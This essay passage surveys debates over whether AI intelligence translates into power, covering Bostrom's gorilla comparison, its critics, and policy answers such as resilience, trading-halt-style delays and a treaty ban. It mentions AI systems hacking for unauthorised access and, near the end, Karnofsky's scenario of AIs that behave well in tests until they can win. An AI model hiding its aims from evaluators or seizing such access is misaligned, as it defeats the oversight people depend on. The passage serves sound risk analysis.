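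Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Patel notes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin must be the most intelligent people in the world. If it is skill with abstract ideas, we might expect physicists to run the world, and they don't. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects companies run by AI to outcompete other companies in the ordinary way, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outwitting everyone.

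Even so, intelligence may be a large part of what power requires. Few people expect someone with an IQ of 70 to become president. Two of the superpowers Bostrom lists also lead to power more directly than skill at physics does. A system good at hacking can get access that nobody gave it, and one good at persuasion can win the trust that Patel describes.

People may also willingly give AI systems power, even if the systems have no ability that people lack. Karnofsky expects companies to let AIs make important decisions and operate robots because it will be profitable, and he thinks armies may let them fly drones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI are, and should be, outside the system, so their view is partly a recommendation. These limits work only while people maintain them, and a company losing customers to a less careful rival has a reason to relax them.

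### The gorilla comparison

Bostrom often explains the link between intelligence and power by comparing people with gorillas, which are stronger than us but whose fate now depends on what we decide to do. In a 2015 NPR interview, he said that our power over other animals comes from our intelligence, and that machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful compared with us.

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla comparison makes listeners picture themselves as helpless without establishing which abilities would make them so. He wants anyone who uses it to say what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who resisted. Otherwise, he says, people slide from software that is better at a task to software that is smarter in general, then to software that pursues a future of its own. He accepts that software connected to important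 systems could do real damage.

Brock is right that the comparison leaves out the abilities, and it isn't obvious which ones matter most. Gorillas can't discuss a plan, write down what they learn or make a rifle, and these look like differences in kind. But people also outnumber gorillas by more than 10,000 to one, and much of the harm to gorillas comes from people clearing forests for farms and mines. An unarmed person alone with a gorilla would have no power over it. We also have advantages over AI that gorillas never had over us. Gorillas didn't build us, can't inspect our brains and could never have switched us off.

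Wars between people are a better guide to whether a difference in degree can be enough, because both sides have the same kind of mind. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 12,000 Sudanese soldiers in a few hours and lost fewer than 50 of its own. The Sudanese could have understood how a machine gun works, but this didn't protect them. The battle is less informative about conflicts between equally armed sides, such as one in which the defenders have AI as good as the attacker's.

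### How to prepare

If the danger comes from speed and number, people can prepare by strengthening the targets they already know about. Kapoor and Narayanan call this *resilience*. They want schools, hospitals and power grid operators to use AI to test their defences, and more organisations to pay people who report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, they would improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials. These measures also work against human attackers, so they are worth having even if nobody builds a superintelligence. O'Reilly describes a conversation in which Narayanan said that AI safety doesn't require extraordinary steps such as a pause in development.

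People can also slow down processes that have become too fast for them to supervise. American stock exchanges, for example, stop trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7% in a day. But an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person could do about ten days' worth of human thinking in that time. A delay therefore helps only if it keeps the AI from acting while people decide what to do.

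If the danger comes from methods that nobody can foresee, strengthening known targets could leave the real target exposed. It would then be safer not to build the system until people can trust its aims. Andrea Miotti has gone further and called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The objection in the Persuasion reply is that restricting AI could also deprive us of its help against asteroids, climate change and famine.

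Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could enforce restrictions of this kind. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. Rivals can match the leading systems within months. Governments might have to license AI models and control who could publish them, and would probably need more powers as the technology improved. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that restrictions make any eventual shock more sudden because fewer people will have prepared for it.

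These are good objections to restricting existing AI systems that people might misuse. They count for less against a decision not to build something nobody has yet, because rivals would have nothing to copy. But if rivals are only a few months behind, one company stopping would delay development by only a few months. A longer delay would require all the leading developers to stop, probably in several countries.

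The case for waiting doesn't depend entirely on a difference in kind. The AIs Karnofsky describes are no cleverer than people, but having them strengthen a power grid would do little good if they were waiting to attack it. Resilience is a better answer when the defenders' AI is trustworthy and the attacker is only slightly ahead.

Developers who decided to wait would also need a way to tell when they could trust a system's aims. Good behaviour in tests would not be enough, since the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario behave well until they can win.
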